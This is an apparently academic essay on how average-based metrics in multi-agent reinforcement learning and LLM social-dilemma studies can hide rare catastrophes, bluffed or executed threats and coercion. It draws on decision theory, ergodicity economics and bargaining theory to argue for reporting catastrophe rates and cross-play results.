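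Rescaling scores to a range from 0 to 1 lets researchers combine games that are scored differently. It preserves the ranking of the systems, but readers may misinterpret the end points. For Atari, researchers usually set 0 at the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 at that of an average human. In the Melting Pot contest, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains, 0 is the worst baseline and 1 the best, and entries can score outside that range. Gorsane and colleagues set the end points at the lowest and highest returns among the algorithms compared. If a researcher applied that rule to the mean returns of A and B alone, A would score 0 and B would score 1. A reader who took 0 to mean "everything destroyed" would think that A was the system with the catastrophes, when it is B.

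### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of a set of scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms across a suite of tasks. Each score is one training run's average over many episodes, so a rare catastrophic episode is already averaged into its run's score before the interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the scores. With ten training runs on each of 26 Atari games, there are 260 scores. The researcher sorts them, drops the 65 lowest and the 65 highest, and averages the remaining 130.

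The effect on a rare catastrophe depends on how the ruined episodes are spread across runs. The table shows three invented cases on a single task, each with ten runs of 100 episodes. A peaceful episode returns 100 and a ruined one returns 0.

| Where the ruined episodes occur | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of the ten runs | 99 | 99 |
| Ten in one run, none in the other nine | 99 | 100 |
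| All 100 in one run, none in the other nine | 90 | 100 |

Trimming makes no difference when every run has the same small flaw, because averaging within the runs has already diluted the damage. But if only one run has the flaw, trimming removes it completely, even if that run's agents destroy themselves every time, whereas the ordinary mean at least falls to 90.

Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons to recommend the interquartile mean. Five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so most researchers use only three to ten. With so few runs, chance determines the result of many comparisons. A few extreme scores can also distort the mean. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one James Bond game, which raised their averages for the entire suite. The median is not sensitive enough, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly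 half the games without changing it, and it needed 50 to 100 runs to become stable. The interquartile mean is less affected by extreme scores than the mean and detects a real improvement with far fewer runs than the median.

They call the best choice of aggregate an open question, and they also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. Such a plot would show the ruined run in the last row of the table, but not the ruined episodes in the first row, where every run scores 99. They also suggest the optimality gap, which measures how far scores fall short of a target. If the target is 100 and no score exceeds it, the gap is 100 minus the mean. That gives 3 for A and 1 for B, so B again ranks ahead.

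The interquartile mean is reasonable for judging which algorithm typically does better, though not for detecting rare catastrophes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because outliers can make an ordinary mean overstate an agent's typical performance. This makes sense for a developer choosing between learning algorithms, who can discard the one run in ten that goes wrong and keep one of the others.

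That only works if the developer can tell which run went wrong. Patterson and colleagues are wary of trimming for a related reason. They saw rare but disastrous failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off and kept losing points until the time limit ended the episode, and in Cliff World, a few learned to always jump off the cliff immediately. They argue that dropping these runs from DQN's results is "simply ignoring its shortcomings". They accept the interquartile mean for collections of environments where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, which they say is what its inventors designed it for. So the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Trimming is reasonable when the extreme scores reflect the choice of games, but misleading when they reflect what the agents did.

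Gorsane and colleagues brought the interquartile mean into multi-agent learning and argued that it fits cooperative settings exactly. It probably hides little conflict there, because agents who all receive the same reward have nothing to gain by threatening one another. They call the restriction to cooperative games a clear limitation of their work. In a mixed-motive game, one of ten training runs might produce agents that bluff and retaliate, and trimming could remove that run even if it matters most.

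### A current case: 200 games per point

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, study social dilemmas on a larger scale than earlier work with language models. They ask a model to write a strategy, instructing it to be, say, altruistic or selfish, and turn the strategy into a short program, instead of having the model choose each move. Groups of these programs then play three repeated games: one about contributing to a public good, one about paying enough into a fund to avert a disaster, and one about sharing a resource such as a fishery. For each mix of collective and selfish strategies, Willis and colleagues sample 200 games, rescale the total reward and plot the average.

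In the fishery, a group can destroy its resource for good. Under the rules in the February 2026 version of the paper, a group whose members all hold back earns 2 per agent in each round, or 40 over the usual 20 rounds. If they all overfish in the first round, each earns 4, the stock falls to zero and nobody earns anything again. Suppose that in two of 200 games everyone overfishes at once, and that in the other 198 everyone holds back. The average is then 39.64 instead of 40. On a graph that runs from the worst possible result to the best, a difference of less than 1% is about the thickness of the line. (This would be undersupply and not mutual destruction, but the arithmetic is the same.)

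The paper gives no measure of spread for these 200 games. It does report standard errors in a later experiment, which simulates people switching to whichever model and instruction seem to be doing best. There, groups of four reached 91% of the best possible welfare in the fishery, with a standard error that rounds to zero over 100 simulations. The mean is therefore very precise, but it would be the same whether every group reached 91% or 91% of groups did perfectly and the rest collapsed immediately. A result for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is similarly ambiguous. In groups of 64, even its collective strategies reached only 50% in the fishery. Half the groups may have wiped out their fish, or a minority in every group may have kept the stock low.

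Neither possibility undermines the paper's main conclusion, which is about frequent failures. Once users had switched towards the more successful set-ups, groups of 64 reached only 4% of the best possible welfare in the public goods game, 15% in the fishery and 23% in the disaster game.

Frequent conflict shows up in the averages just as clearly. In the February version, groups of 16 or more GPT-5 Mini strategies did very badly in the disaster game, partly because some strategies assumed a rota for paying into the fund that nobody had agreed on, then withheld their own payments to punish those who missed their turn. Retaliation that happens in most games lowers the mean. If it happened in one game in 200, only the individual game totals would show it. Willis and colleagues have to compute those totals to get their averages, so they could plot all 200 for each group without running more games.

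## Would the mean suffice if the catastrophe were priced correctly?

System B ranks above System A partly because an episode of mutual destruction scores 0. If it scored −1,000, B's mean would be 89 instead of 99, and A would come first. A defender of averages can therefore blame the rewards and keep the mean. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rational evaluator prefers the system with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
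2. The rewards reflect the true stakes, so an episode's return measures how good or bad the episode was.
3. The mean return over the test episodes estimates the expected return.
4. The mean therefore ranks systems as a rational evaluator would, and a rare catastrophe already has the weight it deserves.

This works in the example. If destruction scores −L instead of 0, B's mean is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × L, or 99 − 0.01L, which falls below A's 97 once L exceeds 200. The argument also fits how researchers define return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that an episode's return plays the same role in reinforcement learning as utility does in utility theory, so an agent that maximises expected return is maximising expected utility.

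The conclusion follows from the listed premises, but only with the added assumption that nothing in one episode affects the next. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise or that assumption.

### What should a catastrophe cost?

Expected utility theory doesn't supply the value of L. According to a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory sets out how agents can be consistent but not what ends they should pursue. The designer of a game has to choose L, and designers usually choose rewards that help agents learn. In a grid world, a burnt orchard lowers the return only by the value of the lost apples, however bad the real disaster it represents would be.

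Knox and colleagues tested how well designers set such prices for self-driving cars, where everyone agrees that crashes are bad. They took reward functions from published research and compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. (One of the nine came from a paper on a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

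They then calculated, for each reward function, the crash rate at which driving would score no better than staying parked. Even under the strictest function, driving would still score better for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

The same test works for A and B. Let $q$ be the highest catastrophe rate an evaluator would accept in return for earning 100 instead of 97 in the other episodes. At that rate the two systems are equally good to the evaluator, so $97 = 100(1-q) - qL$, which gives $L = 3/q - 100$.

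| Highest acceptable catastrophe rate | Price L |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,900 |
| One in a million | 2,999,900 |

A designer who scores ruin at 0 has therefore accepted ruin, probably unintentionally, in up to 3% of episodes in exchange for three extra points.

Low penalties have a practical use. If the penalty for crashing is too high, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the true penalty in the task definition, lowering it only temporarily during training, and reporting the true return separately from the return that includes training aids. This largely answers the complaint that game rewards are made for training, because researchers can train on one reward and evaluate on another. But this isn't yet common practice. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and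 colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

Someone would still have to determine the correct penalty for the catastrophe. For traffic deaths, Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 valuation of a statistical life at $11.6 million. Researchers have no comparable figure for mutual destruction in a game that could represent anything from a price war to an armed conflict.

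### A test without a catastrophe

Even a correct penalty for catastrophe has no effect on the sample mean if no catastrophe occurs during the test. The sample mean is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but researchers usually run the test once. Suppose L is 1,000, so B's true mean is 89. In 100 test episodes, B has a 37% chance of never destroying itself. If it never does, its sample mean is 100 and it ranks above A. Its error bar has zero width because every episode returned the same amount.

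A larger penalty for catastrophe makes the error worse. With L at a million, B's true mean is −9,901, but the researcher still has a 37% chance of measuring 100. One catastrophe in the sample gives a mean of −9,901 and two give −19,902, so the result depends almost entirely on a few episodes.

A count of catastrophes can also miss the risk, since it would be zero in the same 37% of tests. But a reader who sees "no catastrophes in 100 episodes" can tell that the evidence is weak, which is much harder to tell from "mean return 100".

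### Whose price?

Evaluators may also disagree about L for good reasons. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians among those with a stake in how a car drives, and expect the right weights to vary by region even for the same car.

If a researcher reports only a mean return that includes a chosen penalty L for catastrophe, a reader who favours a different penalty can't recalculate the mean. A mean of 89 could come from B with L at 1,000 or from a system that earns 89 in every episode. If the researcher instead reports the catastrophe rate and the mean return of the other episodes, readers can calculate the overall mean with their own L. B has a catastrophe rate of 1% and a mean return of 100 in its other episodes. A reader who sets L at 50 gets 98.5 and prefers B, while one who sets it at 1,000 gets 89 and prefers A.

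Knox and colleagues describe a similar approach to training, multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which designers keep the goals separate and choose their weights only after the agent has learned. They add that somebody often still has to choose the weights before the agent can act. Similarly, a developer who must deploy either A or B still has to decide how heavily to weigh a catastrophe, and reporting the count separately only delays that decision. The count also involves value judgements, because somebody decides which events qualify, and a war that destroys the last tenth of a harvest may count the same as one that destroys everything.

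### Is it rational to give the worst cases extra weight?

The discussion so far has assumed that a rational evaluator maximises expected utility, which Buchak (2017) disputes in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*. She argues that two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and still differ in how much they care about what is guaranteed compared with what is possible. She thinks both can be rational, and that expected utility theory wrongly allows only one way to make the trade-off.

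Her alternative starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement. An improvement with probability $p$ gets a weight of $r(p)$, where $r$ describes the evaluator's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, uncertain improvements count for less.

In her example, someone chooses between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a utility of at least 1, an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. With $r(p) = p^2$, the start-up is worth only $1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 = 3.10$, so the cautious person takes the stable job.

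For System B, the worst outcome is −L, and there is a 99% chance of doing better by 100 + L. An evaluator with $r(p) = p^2$ values it at

$$-L + 0.99^2(100 + L) = 98.01 - 0.0199L$$

B now falls behind A once L exceeds about 51, instead of 200. Squaring the probability gives the same result as running episodes in pairs and averaging the worse return from each pair. The chance that at least one episode in a pair ends in ruin is 1.99%, so this degree of caution roughly doubles the weight of a rare catastrophe. It can't make up for a badly chosen L, since the cautious evaluator still ranks B first when L is 0.

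Buchak's key example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No set of utilities fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning a million has a utility of 1, the first choice implies that a tenth of the utility of five million is less than 0.11, and the second implies that it is more. The 1% chance of nothing seems to matter more when the alternative is certain.

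In a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that don't match their own estimates of what their options are worth. He later argued in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020) that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way to attempt this is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than getting nothing after a long shot, and if the two have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. Buchak argues in her book that her theory is more than expected utility with complicated outcomes.

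Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a different problem. Buchak motivates her theory with isolated choices, but it is meant to apply to a person's whole future, with all its other uncertainties. They find that her model becomes risk-seeking under one natural way of placing the Allais gambles in that larger setting.

An evaluator comparing A and B can likewise be cautious about each episode or about the total. Over 1,000 separate episodes, with ruin scored at 0, B would have about 10 catastrophes on average, and its total would fall below A's only if it had more than 30, so even a fairly cautious evaluator who cares only about the total should choose B. Caution is a reason to reject B mainly if each ruined episode matters in its own right, as it would if each episode stood for a different group of people.

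The philosophical dispute is unsettled, but it makes little difference to what researchers should publish, because Buchak's evaluator and Pettigrew's both need to know how often the catastrophe happens and how bad it is.

### When nothing resets

In a test, a group that destroys itself is back at full strength in the next episode. Suppose instead that destruction ended all future play. B would then earn 100 in its tenth episode only if it had survived all ten, which has a probability of $0.99^{10}$. Over $n$ episodes, B's expected total is $9{,}900 \times (1 - 0.99^n)$, while A earns $97n$.

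| Episodes | A's total | B's expected total | Chance that B has survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 99 | 99% |
| 5 | 485 | 485.2 | 95% |
| 6 | 582 | 579.3 | 94% |
| 100 | 9,700 | 6,276 | 37% |
| 500 | 48,500 | 9,835 | 0.7% |

B's expected total falls behind from the sixth episode and never passes 9,900, however long the series runs. A tester who resets the environment after each episode would still measure a mean of 99.

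The expected return gives the right answer here, but only when it covers all future episodes. The penalty for ruin then doesn't have to be set separately, because it equals the return the group would otherwise have earned. An operator who could switch systems before each episode should use B only when all later episodes together are worth less than 200, the same threshold as before, which means using A until the last three episodes.

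The physicist Ole Peters thinks the problem is expectation itself. A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel copies equals the long-run average of a single copy, and wealth often isn't ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Murray Gell-Mann argue that the expected value of wealth doesn't generally reflect what happens over time, and that it is better to start by assuming people optimise how their own wealth develops.

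Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, apply the idea to learning agents. In one example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone permanently destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

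This example is very close to System B, and here too we can keep using expected value. The direct route's expected lifetime total can't exceed 8,910 points, and the safe route overtakes it on the 23rd trip. The mistake was to average over trips as if the robot came back after each one.

Their other example, a coin-toss game that Peters and Gell-Mann introduced, is harder to answer this way. An agent starts with 100 and bets everything on each toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of the four leave the agent poorer than it started. Over a long game nearly every agent ends up close to zero, while a few very large winners keep the mean rising. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because staking everything maximises expected wealth however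 long the game lasts.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Peters and his co-authors trained a standard learning algorithm on this game, and its policies also lost money over time. They then transformed the returns so that maximising the expected change in the transformed returns would maximise long-run growth. With this change, the same algorithm learned to win. Baumann and colleagues caution that researchers have so far tried such methods only in fairly simple environments, and that nobody has a good measure of how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are.

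Economists have objected strongly to the theory behind this work. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, even for one-off choices, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. The coin toss appeals only to an evaluator whose utility is proportional to wealth, while one with logarithmic utility would refuse to bet everything.

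Doctor and colleagues also show that the growth rate can be a very poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round and leaves less than half a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying the money by ten, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000, which leaves practically nothing. The probability that the second process produces $10 million is above 99.9%. Yet the first has the higher average growth rate, so anyone who ranked the two by growth would choose certain ruin over a tiny risk of it. This happens because growth is measured in logarithms, and the logarithm of a number that close to zero is an enormous negative number.

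The harsher *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) treats Peters's advice as a rule for maximising an investment's growth rate, and quotes his acknowledgement that gamblers have long known the rule as Kelly's 1956 criterion.

Peters's warning still applies to tests that reset, because we can't learn from an average over fresh copies of a group how long a single group will last. But for permanent ruin of the kind B risks, it is simpler to count the value of the lost future and keep using expected utility.

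### A catastrophe that researchers can safely average

Sometimes averaging over a catastrophe is the better choice. In October 2026, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five language models in a game that earlier researchers had designed to study collective action on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they haven't paid. If it falls short, a single lottery destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$. (This is undersupply and not conflict, since no player can attack another.)

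Huynh and colleagues report expected payoffs instead of what the players had left. A player who has paid $x$ scores $40 - x$ if the group reached the target and $(1-p)(40-x)$ if it didn't. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and everyone pays 18. The pool of 108 misses the target, so each player has a 10% chance of keeping the remaining 22 and scores 2.2 whether they keep it or lose it.

There was a good reason not to score the models on their actual payoffs, which reflected bad luck as well as bad play. The same ten random draws decided the lottery in every condition, and all ten happened to fall below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at a risk of 50% or more lost its savings. When each model played with copies of itself, 143 groups missed the target and 96 of them suffered the catastrophe, although the risk levels implied only about 69.

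The premises that cause trouble for System B mostly hold in this game. Huynh and colleagues set the probability themselves, so they didn't have to wait for catastrophes to estimate it. The game defines the loss in its own money. The models never saw the draw, and each game started afresh. Taking the expectation therefore removed only the lottery's noise and kept all the variation in the models' behavior.

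As they acknowledge, their welfare figures still assume a risk-neutral player. At a risk of 10%, paying nothing and missing the target has an expected payoff of 36, while paying a fair share yields a certain 20. They calculate that a player would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85 to prefer the certain 20. That is strong aversion, though slightly less than logarithmic utility implies.

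They also report how often groups reached the target, which readers need alongside the expected payoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached it every time when playing with copies of themselves, but Gemini's expected payoff was 20.0 and Grok's was 5.0, because Grok kept contributing long after the pool was full.

A single player could make a mixed group miss its target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the pool stood at 108 before the final round, exactly one round of fair shares short of the target, it contributed nothing in 92% of its decisions, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Six Gemini players always reached the target, but five of them with one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, a player who withholds the last 2 units cuts the group's combined expected payoff from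 120 to about 12. Groups of five Claude Haiku 4.5 or five Grok players made up the shortfall because they tended to contribute more than they had to, and they succeeded in all 30 games.

Comparing the models' average payoffs within these mixed groups would be misleading because all six players face the same lottery, so whoever pays least has the highest expected payoff, whether or not the group succeeds. Across 150 games that mixed Qwen with Gemini, only 13 groups reached the target, yet Qwen's players had an average payoff 0.8 units higher than Gemini's.

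## Why are threats seldom carried out, and when do tests miss them?

Huynh and colleagues chose the probability of their catastrophe, but the probability that a threat ends in mutual destruction depends on how often one agent threatens another, how often the target refuses, and whether the threatener then carries out the threat. Since an agent never has to act on a threat that works, it can threaten its partner in every episode and rarely follow through.

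The economist Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that the hard part of deterrence is being believed. Saying that you would fight doesn't make it true, and even if it is true, others may doubt it. Nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. A threatener whose demand is refused may therefore back down, so someone who counts only ruined episodes will miss the bluffs as well as the threats that worked.

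### A demand for 80

Suppose two agents have to split 100. One, the threatener, demands a share and will destroy the whole 100 if the other, the target, refuses. Of the possible targets, 98% accept 20 for themselves, and 2% refuse anything below 50. The threatener can't tell which kind it is facing.

| Demand | Targets who accept | Threatener's mean return | Target's mean return | Mean collective return |
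|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 98% | 78.4 | 19.6 | 98 |

An agent that maximises its mean return will demand 80 and accept the destruction of everything in one episode out of 50. The mean collective return is still 98 out of 100, because a total loss lowers the mean only in proportion to its frequency. The collective return also does not show how much the demand shifts from one agent to the other. The threatener gains 28.4 on average and the target loses 30.4, but the total falls by only 2.

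The equality metric does change, because an 80/20 split scores 0.7. But the score would be the same if the target had freely agreed to that split.

Demanding 80 would still get the threatener more on average than an even split if far more targets refused, up to 37.5% of them. At that refusal rate, the group would lose more than a third of what it could have had. The catastrophe rate is only 2% because most targets give in, not because the threatener is careful.

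So far, the threatener loses only its share when it carries out the threat. Suppose it also suffers damage, so that its return in a ruined episode is $-L$ instead of 0. If a fraction $q$ of targets refuse, demanding 80 beats demanding 50 when

$$80(1-q) - qL > 50, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{30}{80+L}$$

| Threatener's return in a ruined episode | Refusal rate below which demanding 80 pays |
|---|---|
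| 0 | 37.5% |
| −100 | 16.7% |
| −1,000 | 2.8% |
| −10,000 | 0.3% |

The more an agent would lose by carrying out a threat, the more confident it has to be that the target will give in. Rational agents will therefore make the most ruinous threats only when they expect to carry them out very rarely, so a test of a few hundred episodes is least likely to catch these threats being carried out. A penalty for ruin may also have to be very large to change what the agent does. If 2% of targets refuse, the agent keeps demanding 80 until its loss from ruin exceeds 1,420, over 14 times the amount the agents are dividing.

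This assumes that the threatener estimates the refusal rate correctly. An agent that overestimates how readily others give in will carry out more of its threats, and a tester will find those more easily.

### Why don't the agents settle?

When a target refuses, both agents get nothing, although each could have had 50. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this kind of waste as the central puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to the war's eventual outcome. This is true even when one side expects to gain more from fighting than it loses.

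Many popular explanations for war don't show why states fail to reach a less destructive deal. The lack of a world government, for example, only explains why nobody stops them from fighting. Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational or who leave the harms of war to others, and finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight.

One is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. If the threatener in the example knew which targets were stubborn, it would offer them 50 and never have to destroy anything. Its mean return would rise from 78.4 to 79.4, and the stubborn targets would get 50 instead of 0. But a target that would settle for 20 gains 30 by passing as stubborn, so every target has a reason to say it is stubborn, and the threatener learns nothing from hearing it. States may also hide their strength, which can lead an opponent to misjudge them. Fearon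 quotes the historian Ian Nish on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Nish suggests that Russians may have held the Japanese army in contempt partly because it was deliberately secretive.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't commit to honouring today's terms once it is stronger. Similarly, a target may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept if the threatener will keep its weapon and can come back for more. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually compensate each other in other ways.

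Test designers can accidentally remove two causes of conflict: uncertainty about what a partner will accept, and deals that can't be enforced. Without these causes, rational agents have little reason to fight, so a peaceful result is weak evidence of how they would behave when the causes are present.

### Agents that have only met their training partners

Even a very long test won't reveal refusals if none of its targets would refuse. Suppose the target in the 80/20 game learns alongside the threatener. It gets 20 when it accepts and 0 when it refuses, so it will probably learn to accept. The pair then earns 100 in every episode. But if the same threatener later meets strangers, 2% of whom refuse, it will destroy everything in 2% of episodes.

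In evaluation, self-play means pairing agents with partners from the same training run, and cross-play means pairing them with partners trained separately. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), which uses the cooperative card game Hanabi, distinguishes cross-play between separate runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms.

A 2021 experiment by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* opens with Schelling's example of a house sale. A buyer's agent has authority to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins the negotiation. But if the seller has committed just as firmly to $19,000, there is no sale. The paper points out that a trained system can carry a commitment like this into its dealings with others.

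They tested this with a repeated game in which two players each choose B or S. The table shows the payoff to player 1, then to player 2.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to make the same choice, but player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S. Each outcome also follows a reasonable principle, since B gives the larger total payoff and S the more equal split. One training method was a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing partners who defect. Some of these agents aimed for the highest total payoff, and others for the highest total minus a penalty for inequality. A second method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), has each agent account for how its updates will affect what the other learns.

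| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both tit-for-tat, aiming for the highest total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both tit-for-tat, with the inequality penalty | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one with each aim | – | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Both LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |

In self-play, each kind of tit-for-tat agent got almost exactly the outcome it aimed for. When agents with different aims met, both nearly always earned nothing. This never happened in self-play, so running more self-play episodes would not have uncovered it. The LOLA agents had no explicit aim beyond their own payoffs, but separate training runs settled on different outcomes, and in cross-play the total payoff fell from 4.03 to 2.00.

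The zero payoffs came from a deadlock, although they look like mutual punishment. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the work, explains that the tit-for-tat agents in this game did not interpret the clash as defection and that each kept choosing its own preferred option.

Punishment did occur in a second game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins are for one agent alone, while others can be collected only if both agents step on them together, which benefits one agent more than the other. The tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it. They could do this by waiting so that neither agent got a coin, which is much closer to an executed threat. On a scale where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best outcome by at least one of the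 two standards of fairness, a pair with different aims scored 0.12. The same pair scored 0.92 with their roles swapped, so a researcher who tested only the swapped roles would have missed the problem even in cross-play.

Cross-play also requires many more tests. Forty training runs give 40 self-play pairs but 1,560 ways to put agents from two different runs into the two roles. For LOLA, Stastny and colleagues sampled 40 of these pairings. If only one of the 40 runs had produced a dangerously stubborn agent, 5% of the pairings would have included it, and a random sample of 40 would have had about a 13% chance of missing it.

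An agent can avoid such deadlocks by accepting more than one standard of fairness. The 2021 draft tries this by having agents announce which aims they would accept and choose at random from those they share. If both players are flexible, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. But each does better by insisting while the other stays flexible. Player 1 gets 4 by insisting on the highest total, and player 2 gets 2 when it is the one insisting. The threatener in the 80/20 game faces much the same temptation, because being inflexible helps it if the other side gives in but ruins both if neither does.

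### When does cross-play make a difference?

Separately trained agents often work well together. Agents trained with the methods that failed in these bargaining games usually cooperated in cross-play in the prisoner's dilemma and in a simpler coin game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) finds that simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. Stastny and colleagues' results suggest that cross-play matters most where agents can share a benefit in several defensible ways and favor different ones.

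A single less cooperative agent can also matter. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When asked for a move without reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round, in self-play and with one another. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected, and every pairing that included it ended up in mutual defection. Under the game's rules, a pair earns a total of 2 points a round when both defect, compared with 6 when both cooperate.

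This failure would have been easier to anticipate than the one in 2021, because Llama-3-8B also defected in self-play. The larger models had perfect scores in the original game, but they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time in six new dilemmas with randomly chosen payoffs and the neutral labels "Circle" and "Square". Their cooperation in the original game depended on its wording as well as on their partners.

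In competitive games, self-play can hide a steep decline in how well an agent plays against other opponents. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained against each other, and their win rates stayed near 50% throughout. But over 4,000 further episodes of training, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Each agent had specialized in beating the other. Language models' results can also change with their opponents. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as a werewolf, a player with a hidden hostile role, against other models, but only 37% against copies of itself. These games have winners and losers, so neither result shows a joint loss, but both show that a score against one opponent may be a poor guide to performance against another.

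Two agents that make threats don't necessarily ruin each other when they meet. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that learned to extort partners who adapted to them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two of these extorters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained without varied partners, however, ended up in mutual defection. These results support Hammond and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate agents against diverse partners, although no evaluation can include every partner an agent may meet.

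### Threats that work

If every target accepts 20, the collective return is 100 and no episode ends in ruin. The group therefore scores the same on both measures as one that splits everything evenly.

*Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?*, presented at ICML 2026, demonstrates this with agents that forage for rewards. One agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise its peers, who cannot penalise it in return. The group learned to earn high rewards and scored almost the same on standard metrics as a group without a Tyrant. A coercion index, which tracks how the peers give way to credible threats, revealed the difference. The paper borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between agreement reached through reasons and behaviour that somebody steers for their own ends. Researchers sometimes say a high-reward group has reached a "consensus", although its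 members may only be avoiding punishment.

In the 80/20 game, a researcher could measure coercion by removing the threatener's power to destroy and rerunning the game. If the agents then split the 100 evenly, the threat had reduced the target's share by 30. Perolat and colleagues made a similar comparison when they removed the beam, but they were studying how tagging affected the harvest.

Even if successful coercion does not lower the total reward, it makes the group's peace depend on the target continuing to give in. Coercion is also much easier to observe than an executed threat. In 20 episodes of the 80/20 game, with 2% of targets refusing, the threatener makes its demand 20 times, but there is a 67% chance that the researcher will see no destruction. Recording threats would therefore give an early warning that recording only ruined episodes would probably miss. The researcher would still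 need to test with different partners to learn how often strangers will refuse.

Training methods with similar average returns can produce very different behavior, even when the agents have no conflict of interest. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared methods for training agents to share out tasks and found 121 pairs whose mean returns were within 1% of each other. In 31% of these pairs, one method left agents idle, with no useful task, at least twice as much as the other. The "conflicts" it counts are cases where agents choose the same task, so the paper provides evidence about what averages leave out, but not about threats.

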